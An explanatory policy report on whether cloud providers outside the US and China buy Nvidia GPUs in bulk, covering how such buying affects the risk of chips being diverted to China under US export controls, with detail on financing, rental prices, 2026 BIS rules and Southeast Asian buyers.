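# Will cloud providers in third countries buy Nvidia GPUs in bulk, and what would that mean for chip diversion?

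## What is being asked, and why does it matter for export controls?

In October 2023, Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *AI chip smuggling into China*, a study of how Nvidia's AI chips might reach China despite US export controls. One route they described ran through front companies. These companies would have a real cloud computing business in a country like Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Vietnam, order chips in bulk, and send most of them on to China. Grunewald and Aird expected it to become "more normal and common" for cloud providers in these and other countries to buy large quantities as demand for Nvidia's chips and the supply of them grew, and as these regions developed (p. 52).

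This forecast is about ordinary purchases by cloud providers, which matter for export controls because a smuggler's bulk order stands out less where such orders are routine. In a country where nobody else orders thousands of chips, such an order is an obvious warning sign to the seller. Grunewald and Aird used this point to argue that smugglers could move more chips through front companies over time, but they gave no date, number or probability.

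Grunewald and Aird's reasons were mostly about demand. Many of the countries that a smuggler might use wanted more computing power, and plenty of cloud providers already ran data centres there. A few firms, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, dominated much of the cloud market outside China, but it also had many small and mid-size providers, including start-ups that specialised in computing for AI. A single frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable models) by then needed tens of thousands of chips. In mid-2023, the US start-up Inflection was planning a cluster of 22,000. Because a provider has to serve several customers, Grunewald and Aird thought that even a fairly small one could order tens of thousands of chips without seeming odd. Nvidia also planned to triple its output of the H100, then its best chip, to between 1.5 and 2 million in 2024. Grunewald and Aird expected the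 shortage of 2023 to ease by 2025, though they allowed that demand might keep pace with production.

Grunewald and Aird had no figures for imports of AI chips, so they judged demand in each country from rough proxies: electronics imports, private investment in AI, the number of data centres and the number of Nvidia distributors. Indonesia, for example, had at least 59 data centres with space to let, which suggests that a provider could find room there but not that it could find customers for a thousand GPUs. The argument from frontier labs is even weaker evidence of where the chips would be, because a lab can rent chips anywhere with a good network connection. Grunewald and Aird mentioned an Emirati group whose new supercomputers were to be located in the United States.

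This mobility can both reduce and increase demand for providers in Southeast Asia, because local customers can rent chips in Virginia and foreign customers, including Chinese ones, can rent chips in Malaysia. Grunewald and Aird excluded Chinese firms' lawful use of chips abroad from their study, so it is not among the reasons they gave. The US government has since considered this source of demand important enough to regulate.

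### Chips, servers and the companies that rent them out

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many calculations in parallel, which suits it to training and running AI models. This report concerns Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, such as the A100 of 2020, the H100 of 2022 and the later Blackwell generation, not its gaming GPUs. Buyers usually get them already built into servers, which are computers that sit in racks in a data centre. Server makers (OEMs) such as Supermicro and Dell build these machines, often with eight GPUs in each. A server comes ready to run and includes the interconnect chips that carry data between the GPUs.

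A cloud provider rents out computing power over a network. A neocloud is a cloud provider whose main business is renting out GPUs; the AI start-ups that Grunewald and Aird had in mind would be called neoclouds today. A colocation provider rents out a building, with power and cooling, where other companies install their own equipment. These distinctions matter for working out who has the chips. For example, a neocloud might own 2,000 GPUs, keep them in a colocation provider's building in Malaysia, and rent them all to a software company in Singapore. Nvidia would know the neocloud, and an inspector visiting the site would meet the colocation provider, but Nvidia and the inspector may never deal with the software company.

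Chips differ a good deal in power, so analysts measure capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. A chip 2.5 times as powerful as an H100 counts as 2.5 H100e. The US export rules use a different unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak number of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that 12 million TPP is about 750 H100s or H200s, or about 16,000 TPP per chip. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 although it has more memory. TPP measures only arithmetic, so a conversion based on it leaves out other things that buyers pay for.

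### How a legally exported chip can reach a Chinese user

The United States began to restrict China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, said in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that the measures aimed to limit China's ability to buy and make "certain high-end chips used in military applications". The rule itself listed weapons of mass destruction, military modernization and human rights abuses as the uses of concern (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS wrote more directly about how advanced AI models could aid weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The controls limit how many advanced chips China gets but do not ban all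 sales. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, and The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) mentions limited shipments of the H200 under licence. In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Tim Fist argued that smuggling should ideally stay at tens or hundreds of chips a year, well below what one AI lab needs. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives the same two researchers' estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone.

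A chip that Nvidia sells lawfully to a company in Malaysia can end up serving a Chinese user through diversion or remote access. Diversion means moving the chip, without the required licence, to a user or place other than the declared one. Grunewald and Aird describe a version in which the buyer takes delivery, relabels the servers as uncontrolled goods and exports them, most likely by air, to a front or trading company in China. A thousand H100s fill 125 eight-GPU servers at about 123 kg each, so diverting them this way means exporting about 15 tonnes of freight under false papers. With remote access, the servers stay in the Malaysian data centre and a Chinese customer rents them over the network. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (WilmerHale, 2026) explains that BIS had earlier advised that this kind of service fell outside its rules, because the provider ships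 no hardware, software or technology to the customer.

A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre, in any country, that will supply more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. If a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, even though the chips have not moved.

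In practice, diversion and remote access still differ a great deal. An inspector can catch diversion by counting servers, but only customer records would reveal Chinese tenants using those servers remotely. Remote access is also easier to undo. Grunewald and Aird noted in 2023 that Chinese users of foreign clouds might lose their access, and that owning chips is sometimes preferable for that reason. BIS can press a provider in Malaysia to drop a tenant, but it has no comparable leverage over a server already in Shenzhen.

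A provider that buys 5,000 GPUs and rents them openly to a Chinese company therefore fits the 2023 forecast. It is a cloud provider in a third country (one other than the United States and China, through which chips or computing power may reach Chinese users), and it has bought in bulk without smuggling anything. Since November 2026, however, it may be breaking US rules.

### What would show that the forecast was right

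Whether cloud providers in third countries buy Nvidia GPUs in bulk now is a factual question, and the answer depends on what companies, governments and reporters have disclosed about orders in 2025 and 2026. A few very large purchases would not settle it, for reasons explained below.

Whether cloud providers in third countries keep buying depends on who rents the GPUs and on what BIS permits. The November 2026 rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the company receiving them, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States. In the Straits Times article *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, Garekar (2026) wrote that the crackdown could end the region's data-centre boom. A forecast about bulk buying could easily be right for 2025 and wrong for 2027.

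The forecast matters because all this buying might make diversion easier. Grunewald and Aird ranked local demand for AI chips as the most important factor in whether a smuggler could procure them in a country, because large orders from unexpected places look suspicious. Fist and Grunewald argue more simply in their CNAS paper that more chips mean more opportunities for diversion. Both arguments are plausible, but they hold only if sellers and officials don't check each order more closely as orders multiply, which is far from certain. BIS chose its five countries because it saw "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, and most buyers in them now face more scrutiny than they did in 2023.

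Grunewald and Aird did not define "large" in the forecast, so any test has to set a minimum size. About 1,000 GPUs in a purchase by one buyer seems reasonable. That is about $35 million of chips at the $35,000 they took as the retail price of an H100. It is also the bottom of the range of 1,000 to 60,000 a year they assumed for a single front company, and roughly ten times what they thought a small firm would buy from a distributor in a year. A thousand H100s total about 16 million TPP, a third more than the threshold in the November 2026 rule, so a provider that made one such purchase and rented all of it to Chinese companies would need a licence.

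The threshold is a number of chips because sellers take orders in units. H100-equivalents are a better measure of how much computing power a Chinese user would gain. The two measures diverge over time, since a thousand chips bought in 2026 will usually provide far more computing power than a thousand bought in 2023.

"Normal" is harder to define because it depends on what the seller expects. A workable test is whether a country has several unrelated buyers of this size every year, none of which would seem unusual to Nvidia or the server maker. Subsidiaries of one group would count as a single buyer, as would companies that share owners or staff, because a smuggling network might well set up more than one front.

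The test also excludes a country where one company accounts for most of the boom. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal. Megaspeed denies diverting any to China. Purchases on that scale can greatly increase a country's import figures, but they don't show whether an unknown mid-size provider there could order 2,000 GPUs without Nvidia treating the order as unusual.

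Outsiders cannot see how Nvidia's sales staff decide which orders are unusual, so the evidence on this last point will be indirect. Repeat orders are one sign that Nvidia regards a buyer's purchases as routine. Another is the type of buyer, since an order from a telecoms operator with its own data centres needs less explanation than one from a recently registered firm. In the five countries, most non-US buyers now also need a licence from BIS, so an order that Nvidia regards as routine can still wait on a government review.

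## What does a cloud provider need before it can buy thousands of GPUs?

A cloud provider in Malaysia or Thailand may need a BIS licence before it can buy GPUs in bulk, and this is the newest of several requirements. Nvidia also has to set chips aside for it, it usually has to borrow most of the money, and it needs a building with enough power and cooling. It needs customers early on, because lenders want to see a signed contract before they pay for hardware. But customers want a delivery date, which the provider can't promise until Nvidia has given it one.

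### How an order travels from Nvidia to a data centre

A large order usually begins with talks with Nvidia. Grunewald and Aird interviewed a former employee of an AI chip company and a person involved in placing a large GPU order, and concluded that big technology companies and cloud providers often negotiate with Nvidia directly, even if a server maker will build the machines. This can get them a lower price and better access to chips during a shortage. Nvidia also learns about the buyer, because it prefers customers who will stay for years or promote its brand. If the buyer is a cloud provider, Nvidia sometimes wants to know whom it intends to serve.

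The cloud provider probably places its order with one of Nvidia's partners, often a server maker working from Nvidia's reference design. Nvidia still decides which customers receive chips and when, which the industry calls allocation. When the provider's turn comes, the server maker ships the machines to the provider's own data centre or to a colocation facility. Technicians connect them to power, cooling and a network, test them, and hand them over to the first tenants.

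Nvidia therefore learns most about a buyer while deciding whether to supply it. After delivery, the provider can replace its tenants, and the tenants can pass the GPUs on to someone else. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm that helps arrange some GPU rentals, mentions renters who split up their clusters and sublet the parts, though the firm's staff had only heard of this. If it is common, even the provider may not know who is using its machines.

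Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note in its annual report for the year to January 2026, lists server makers, distributors, cloud providers and AI developers among the company's direct customers. Many server makers have their headquarters in Taiwan, and Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwan-based customers came from end customers in the United States and Europe. The use of an estimate suggests that Nvidia doesn't routinely record the final buyer of every chip, though its sales staff may know more about individual orders.

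Buyers typically have little or no contact with Nvidia when they buy from a distributor. However, Grunewald and Aird also found that distributors don't usually keep large stocks of GPUs, even when there is no shortage. Distributors are therefore poorly placed to supply 8,000 GPUs at once, although buying from them is the easiest way to stay unknown to Nvidia. A buyer who wants that many has to talk to a server maker and to Nvidia, or spread small orders over many distributors.

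Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* (December 2025) argues that Nvidia's reliance on distributors, integrators and other partners makes export rules harder to enforce, because the rules depend on who finally uses the chips. That fairly describes how the hardware moves, but Nvidia controls the allocation of bulk orders, which gives it a chance to question buyers and learn things the paperwork alone wouldn't reveal. This account of allocation comes from a handful of anonymous interviews in 2023, and Nvidia doesn't publish its criteria.

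### A place in the queue

Allocation matters because Nvidia doesn't raise its prices enough to bring demand down to supply. Nvidia explains in *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of the same annual report, that its prices generally don't follow short-term changes in its costs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that in late 2026 Nvidia was absorbing higher component costs to honour orders it had already accepted, and that it planned to revise prices in its next fiscal year, which begins around the end of January 2027. A provider with an accepted order therefore has a place in the queue and the old price, while one that orders later may get neither.

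Nvidia's manufacturing lead times have passed twelve months for some products, and Nvidia sometimes places component orders it can't cancel, based on forecasts of customer demand. Demand from a repeat buyer is easier to forecast than demand from a new one, which is probably another reason for Nvidia to favour firms it knows.

### What 8,000 GPUs cost and what they earn

Suppose a provider wants 8,000 of Nvidia's B300, a later Blackwell GPU, in 1,000 eight-GPU servers. Buyers negotiate server prices privately, so any cost estimate is rough. Grunewald and Aird used $35,000 as the retail price of an H100 in 2023. At that price, the chips alone would cost $280 million. The total would probably be higher, because the B300 is newer and more powerful and the servers also need processors, memory, storage and networking.

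Server prices rose in early 2026 too. Contract prices for two common types of memory were on track to reach four and five times their level of a year earlier, and SemiAnalysis found that server makers then raised their prices by much more than the extra cost of the components. The rest of this example assumes a round $500,000 a server, or $500 million for the whole order, though a real quote could easily be $100 million higher or lower.

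SemiAnalysis equates a 50-megawatt cluster with about 24,000 GB300 GPUs, which Nvidia sells in racks of 72, or about 2.1 kilowatts per GPU. That figure is only roughly right for eight-GPU servers, but it implies that 8,000 GPUs in such servers would need about 17 megawatts. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so the building needs cooling on the same scale. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $15 million a year, which is small compared with the price of the servers.

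The hard part is finding a site that can supply this much power. Nvidia describes expanding energy capacity as a complex process that takes several years and involves regulatory and technical obstacles as well as construction. A cloud provider can avoid most of the delay by renting space from a colocation provider, but SemiAnalysis reports that demand pushed up colocation prices in early 2026. Servers that arrive before the space is ready earn nothing while they sit in a warehouse, and they can also look suspicious. US officials began asking about Megaspeed partly because it had imported more chips than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold, according to Tom's Hardware.

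A year has 8,760 hours, so 8,000 GPUs that customers use 70% of the time provide about 49 million GPU-hours a year. One measure of the price per GPU-hour is the B300 index from Liquid Compute, a New York start-up that is building an exchange for computing capacity and tracks more than 200 data-centre companies. Its chief executive, Ronit Jain, gave a price of $4.55 for November 2025 in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). The index stood at $7.72 at the end of October 2026 and $7.19 in late November.

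| B300 price per hour | Yearly income at 70% use | Price for every hour of the year that gives the same income |
|---|---|---|
| $4.55 (November 2025) | $223 million | $3.19 |
| $7.72 (end of October 2026) | $379 million | $5.40 |
| $7.19 (late November 2026) | $353 million | $5.03 |

The last column shows one reason why long contracts can be cheaper than the index without hurting the provider. A customer who reserves all 8,000 GPUs around the clock pays for idle hours too, so $3.19 from that customer is worth as much as $4.55 from occasional users when 30% of the hours go unsold. The provider also saves the cost of finding many small customers, and it can give up some income in exchange for knowing next year's price.

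Index prices differ from contract prices for other reasons too. Rentals of at least six months make up most of the market by value, but their prices are negotiated privately and rarely appear in public databases. Public price lists mostly cover short rentals. SemiAnalysis explains that providers tend to keep on-demand prices fixed for long periods and let the share of GPUs in use vary, so these prices often change only after contract prices do. Customers may also pay different rates from those posted.

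Measures of GPU rental prices can differ widely. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the median advertised price of an H100 in mid-October 2026 at $3.53 an hour, 29% above an index of actual transactions. The gap was wider for the B300. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put its implied price at $10.85 on 28 November, about 50% above Liquid Compute's figure from the same week. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports that Nebius, a large neocloud, raised its on-demand B300 price from $7.85 to $9.50 on 1 October. Some indices combine different types of price. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighted average of posted prices and surveys of contracts.

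The two ends of the range, $223 million and $379 million, are therefore best read as what the same machines could earn in two different markets. A provider that signed a five-year contract in November 2025 would have missed most of the increase. SemiAnalysis found that some H100 customers renewed in 2026 at the same price they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

### Borrowing against a customer's contract

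Few small providers have $500 million, so they usually borrow. The provider first signs an offtake contract, in which a customer commits to rent a large block of GPUs, typically for four or five years. On the strength of that contract, a lender advances most of the purchase price and takes the GPUs as security. The customer's payments then repay the loan. Because the loan lasts as long as the contract, the provider is unlikely to still owe money when it has to find a new customer at an unknown price. SemiAnalysis calculates that most such projects lock in a yearly return of 10% to 20%.

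In July 2026, for example, Nebius raised about $775 million in debt against GPUs it had already installed and payments its customers had contracted to make, Asianet Newsable reports. A new provider would have no installed GPUs to borrow against, and might not have customer contracts either.

Lenders care about the tenant's credit because the GPUs are poor security on their own. Suppose the provider in the example borrows $400 million for five years at 10% interest and repays it in equal yearly instalments of about $106 million. A tenant paying $3.19 for every hour brings in $223 million a year, about twice the instalment. If this tenant goes bankrupt and the next one will pay only half as much, the income drops to $112 million. That leaves $6 million after the loan repayment, which wouldn't cover the electricity. The lender could seize the servers, but it would be selling them into the same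 weak market.

As late as 2025, most observers expected rents for older GPUs to fall steeply, and financial analysts criticised providers that spread the cost of their chips over six years. A lender who shared that view would rely mainly on the tenant's payments to recover the loan, since the hardware would provide only modest security.

A provider can make up for a weak tenant, or its own short history, by bringing in a stronger company. Sometimes one of the largest cloud companies signs the contract and resells the computing power to an AI lab, so the lender can rely on the cloud company's credit rating. Customers can also pay in advance. SemiAnalysis reports that some AI developers agreed to prepay more than 20% on contracts of four years or longer, which used to be unusual. On a five-year contract, 20% is a year's rent, which in the example would be $223 million, or almost half the price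 of the servers.

Nvidia itself now gives some providers financial support. It has disclosed $32 billion of agreements with neoclouds under which it sells them hardware and takes a share of their rental income above a guaranteed minimum, Tom's Hardware reports. Hudson Labs, a financial analysis firm, reads Nvidia's August 2026 filing as obliging it to buy committed capacity that AI clouds fail to sell. Few lenders would question Nvidia's ability to honour such a promise. Nvidia also guarantees some AI cloud partners' data-centre leases against default, up to a total of $3.5 billion, according to its finance chief, Colette Kress, quoted by Jon Peddie Research (2026).

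Nvidia probably learns far more about the provider from these arrangements than from an ordinary sale, because a company that guarantees a lease or shares in the rent has reason to look at the tenants.

A licence requirement complicates the borrowing. In the four Southeast Asian countries that the November 2026 rule names, a non-US provider may have to sign a tenant, reserve a building and arrange a loan before it knows whether BIS will license the chips. The tenant, landlord and lender might each reasonably wait for BIS to decide, while BIS may want to know who the tenant is first. A lender's ideal tenant can also be the wrong one for BIS. For example, a big Chinese technology company may have excellent credit, and some Asian providers built their plans around such tenants. Mistakes are hard to undo, because Nvidia generally doesn't take back chips it has shipped.

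### Has the shortage eased since 2023?

Grunewald and Aird assumed the shortage would ease by 2025 because in other markets suppliers expand to meet demand and strong demand attracts competitors. Nvidia did expand. It reported data-centre revenue of $51.2 billion for the quarter to October 2025 (Nvidia, 2025) and $107.6 billion for the same quarter a year later. The newest systems are more expensive, so Nvidia's chip output may not have doubled, but it probably grew substantially.

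For a while in 2025 the assumption looked right, at least for renters. SemiAnalysis called GPU rental "a buyers' market" in an earlier article, and its index of one-year H100 contracts reached a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025. Providers had plenty of GPUs to rent out, and most people expected Blackwell chips to lower the price of older ones.

Demand then grew faster than expected. In November 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "cloud GPUs are sold out". The H100 index rose almost 40% to $2.35 by March 2026, although the H100 was already an old chip. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s around that time, half the providers it asked had none left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

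Liquid Compute's price for the B300 followed a similar pattern, rising 70% between November 2025 and the end of October 2026 and then falling 7% in under a month. Jain blamed the recent drop on Asian providers who had lost their Chinese customers and were trying to sell the spare capacity in the United States. But he also said the price had begun to fall during October, before BIS published its rule, so the rule can't be the whole explanation. In late November the B300 still cost 58% more than a year before. Liquid Compute has a commercial interest in attention to its index, but other measures show a similar trend. In *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, Sarı (2026) found that the median on-demand price for the newest group of GPUs rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the price of the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Some of the increase probably came from more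 powerful chips joining the newest group, since each median covers whatever GPUs providers listed that month.

Nvidia's dependence on suppliers helps explain why it couldn't simply make more GPUs. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor, and advanced packaging, the manufacturing step that joins the two. Few companies can do either at scale. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $50.3 billion in October 2025 to $95.2 billion three months later, according to Fortune (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that they then rose to $119 billion, $279 billion and, by late October 2026, $390 billion. Nvidia attributed the last increase mainly to multiyear memory agreements, which may cover ordinary memory as well as HBM.

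There is less evidence that packaging was holding back shipments. Nvidia announced a new partnership with SPIL, a packaging company, in November 2026 and disclosed an agreement with another, Amkor, which shows only that it wanted more capacity. In April, SemiAnalysis was more worried about memory and about TSMC's capacity to make the most advanced processors.

In November Kress, by then also Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that demand still exceeded supply. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but its purchase commitments are stronger evidence because it will have to pay for them. They also suggest that more chips are coming. Nvidia expects $203 billion of the purchases to fall in the fiscal year that begins in early 2027. Whether this ends the shortage depends on demand, and Nvidia forecasts that its revenue will grow by about 75% that year.

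Grunewald and Aird were therefore roughly right about the rental market for older chips for most of 2025, but wrong about new chips from the end of that year. They had cautioned that demand might keep pace with production, which is close to what happened.

### Small buyers outside the United States

Scarcity puts a small foreign provider at a disadvantage on almost all of these conditions. It has less history with Nvidia than a large US customer, so it will probably wait longer and is more likely to order at new prices. Nvidia warns in its annual report that less-capitalised companies in particular may struggle to finance large projects. SemiAnalysis found that higher server prices in early 2026 led some operators to delay or abandon deployments, though it did not say where these operators were.

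Most of Nvidia's financial help has not gone to cloud providers in third countries. Of the $118 billion it could have to pay under its guarantees, $105 billion relates to a single campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. The share of Nvidia's revenue from customers with headquarters outside the United States fell from 48% in fiscal 2024 to 31% in fiscal 2026. That share is a poor measure of cloud providers' purchases, because it includes Taiwanese server makers that build for US buyers and because restrictions on sales to China would have reduced it. In dollars, revenue from foreign customers rose from about $54 billion in fiscal 2025 to $67 billion in fiscal 2026.

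Other figures are more encouraging for smaller providers. Nvidia's sales to AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises reached $47.5 billion in the quarter to October 2026, almost triple the figure a year earlier, while sales to the largest cloud companies grew by 71%. This suggests that the largest companies haven't taken all the chips, but the category is broad and includes big US neoclouds, so it doesn't show how a 2,000-GPU provider in Jakarta fared.

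High rents also make it more attractive to be a provider, if one can get the hardware. SemiAnalysis describes a loop in which neoclouds see supply tightening and rush to buy more servers before prices rise further, which tightens supply again. A Malaysian provider that received its B300s in 2025 and rented them on short contracts would have done very well the following year. Scarcity also gives providers some protection if they lose a tenant. The Asian providers described by The Business Times had lost their expected Chinese customers, but they were trying to resell while prices were still far above those of 2025.

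Grunewald and Aird thought that in 2023 even an efficient smuggling operation might have failed to obtain GPUs in large quantities because Nvidia had too few to sell. A front company in 2026 would also face a shortage, and would have to persuade Nvidia to favour it over established firms. A foreign newcomer with enough money can clearly do this, though. Megaspeed, which denies diverting chips to China, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia within a few years of its founding, while most buyers were complaining that they couldn't get enough GPUs.

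## Which cloud providers outside the United States and China buy in bulk, region by region?

The revenue of Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary doesn't reliably show how many GPUs cloud providers in Southeast Asia buy, because its accounts record which Nvidia company made a sale, and the servers may go elsewhere. The subsidiary booked $104 billion in 2025, 72% more than the year before, according to *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times story republished by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. The story notes that Nvidia also books some of its Taiwan and China revenue through Singapore.

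According to its annual report, Nvidia received about $67 billion in revenue in the year to January 2026 from all customers with headquarters outside the United States. The Singapore unit alone booked more than that, so if the two sets of accounts are comparable, at least $37 billion of its revenue came from American customers. They may not be fully comparable, since a subsidiary's accounts can include sales to other Nvidia companies.

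Singapore also doesn't have enough electricity to run that many GPUs. At the $500,000 a server assumed earlier, $104 billion would buy about 208,000 eight-GPU servers, which would need about 3.5 gigawatts. The Singapore government put the capacity of all the country's data centres at about 1.4 gigawatts in 2024. Even if half the revenue was for something other than GPUs, the remaining servers would need more than that. Singapore stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022 because it was short of power, and it still approves few, according to ServerNews' *По бумагам всё чисто*, a Russian summary of a DigiTimes report. Many Singapore companies therefore put their servers in Malaysia.

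### Customs records and ownership estimates

Customs records are more useful here because they track the goods, but two countries' records of the same trade can disagree. Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, compared Malaysian and Chinese trade records in an analysis listed in its *Geopolitics of AI*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. She finds the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Some of the gap could have innocent explanations, because importers and exporters don't always name the same country when goods pass through a third port, and "servers" includes ordinary machines without GPUs.

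Either way, the gap makes it unreliable to estimate Malaysia's GPU stock by subtracting its recorded server exports from its server imports. The result would include $3.2 billion of servers that Chinese customs had already counted in China.

The Malaysian government doesn't seem to have a reliable count of GPUs either. In November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said a new law would make data centres report their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). He said the government needed to know who operated each data centre and where it was.

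Estimates of chip ownership avoid the customs problem. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world total at about that time at more than 15 million H100e. That leaves somewhat over 4 million for everyone else, including Chinese companies and American AI labs. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of these remaining owners, but it thinks neoclouds are probably the most important group after the largest cloud companies.

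These figures count chips by the owner's headquarters. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not cover where the chips are, so a Google GPU in Johor counts as American. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's chart based on Epoch AI and Federal Reserve data, gives shares by country: 75% for the United States, 15% for China, under 5% for the European Union and 5% for all other countries. Five percent of 15 million H100e is 750,000 for all of Southeast Asia, the Gulf, India, Japan, South Korea and Latin America. But MUFG describes the American share as computing power the country "controls", which could mean ownership or location.

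Some published rankings are misleading. Voronoi (2025), a site that publishes data graphics, ranks the United Arab Emirates second in the world, with more than 23 million H100e from about 188,000 chips. That is over 120 H100e per chip, and the total is more than Epoch AI counted worldwide. The ranking probably includes planned data centres.

Testing the forecast therefore requires going through purchases one at a time and separating plans from hardware. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) sorts each owner's Nvidia GPUs into deployed, installing and announced. The labels below are similar. "Announced" means a plan or a signed deal, "licensed" means the US government has approved the export, "delivered" means the chips have arrived, and "running" means customers are using them.

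### Southeast Asia

Malaysia has the largest market of the four Southeast Asian countries that the November 2026 rule names. Its government has approved about 385.7 billion ringgit (roughly $93 billion) of investment in data centres and AI infrastructure since 2021, according to The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) reports that 55 of the country's 117 approved data-centre projects were operating in November 2026, and that it had secured electricity for a 12.3-gigawatt pipeline.

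None of these figures measures GPU purchases. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that all the AI chips in the world needed a little over 10 gigawatts, so the 12.3 gigawatts for Malaysia alone reflects reserved power connections more than chip orders. Johari has said that operators will have to pay for capacity they book and don't use, which suggests he thinks some have booked too much.

Much of the investment is also American. Kenanga Investment Bank told The Business Times that the clients of the Malaysian builders it follows are mostly the largest US cloud companies, including Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Tan (2026) puts such companies' investment in AI infrastructure across Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand at more than $21 billion. If Microsoft fills a building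 in Johor with its own GPUs, that doesn't make it any more normal for a Malaysian provider to order 2,000 of them.

Without these companies, the list of buyers in Malaysia is short. Megaspeed, the Singapore company described earlier, is by far the largest with documented purchases. Bitdeer, a Nasdaq-listed company based in Singapore that also mines cryptocurrency, started a cloud service in Malaysia on Nvidia's GB200 racks in January 2026. Bitdeer (2026) does not give the number of racks. At 72 GPUs a rack, the company would need 14 to pass the threshold of 1,000 GPUs. It intends the service for businesses and research institutions around the world.

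Aolani, another Singapore cloud company, planned to rent computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. DigiTimes reported in May 2026 that Aolani was already buying Nvidia servers through Aivres, a US-registered supplier, and renting them to ByteDance. In November, CNA still described the arrangement as a plan and reported that some banks had stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for it after the new US rule. At least part of Aolani's purchase should therefore count as announced.

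In September 2026 Firmus, an Australian neocloud with Nvidia among its shareholders, signed a multi-year contract to supply OpenAI from two Malaysian data centres, using Nvidia's new Vera Rubin generation of chips. The deal raised Firmus's contracted capacity across all customers above 900 megawatts, enough for more than 400,000 GPUs at the 2.1 kilowatts each assumed earlier. The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed Firmus signs deal with OpenAI for Malaysia data centre capacity* reports that Firmus was then operating only two data centres, one in Australia and one in Singapore. Five others were under development in various countries.

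In most of these deals, a big foreign tenant commits before the provider buys the chips. *New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips*, an article on the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET, describes one such arrangement, as two people explained it to The New York Times. Alibaba would commit to becoming a customer, a regional company such as Megaspeed would use that commitment to raise money for Nvidia chips, and a data-centre operator such as YTL would house them. Apart from the tenant's identity, this is an ordinary offtake contract. In Malaysiakini's *YTL Power denies Johor data centre facilitated Nvidia chip transfers to China*, YTL denies that its Johor site helped to divert chips and describes its business there as colocation, with large US cloud companies among its customers. If that is right, YTL houses other companies' GPUs, and counting it as a buyer would count the same chips twice.

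This market can move quickly from local buyers to American ones. Bridge Data Centres, a colocation provider that the US firm Bain Capital controls, had set aside 68.4 megawatts in Malaysia for Singapore's Megaspeed. In February 2026 it told its lenders that the Los Angeles cloud provider Zenlayer would take all of it, according to ServerNews' *Bridge Data Centres выгнала из своих ЦОД сингапурское ИИ-неооблако Megaspeed*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. At 2.1 kilowatts per GPU, that is enough power for about 32,000 GPUs.

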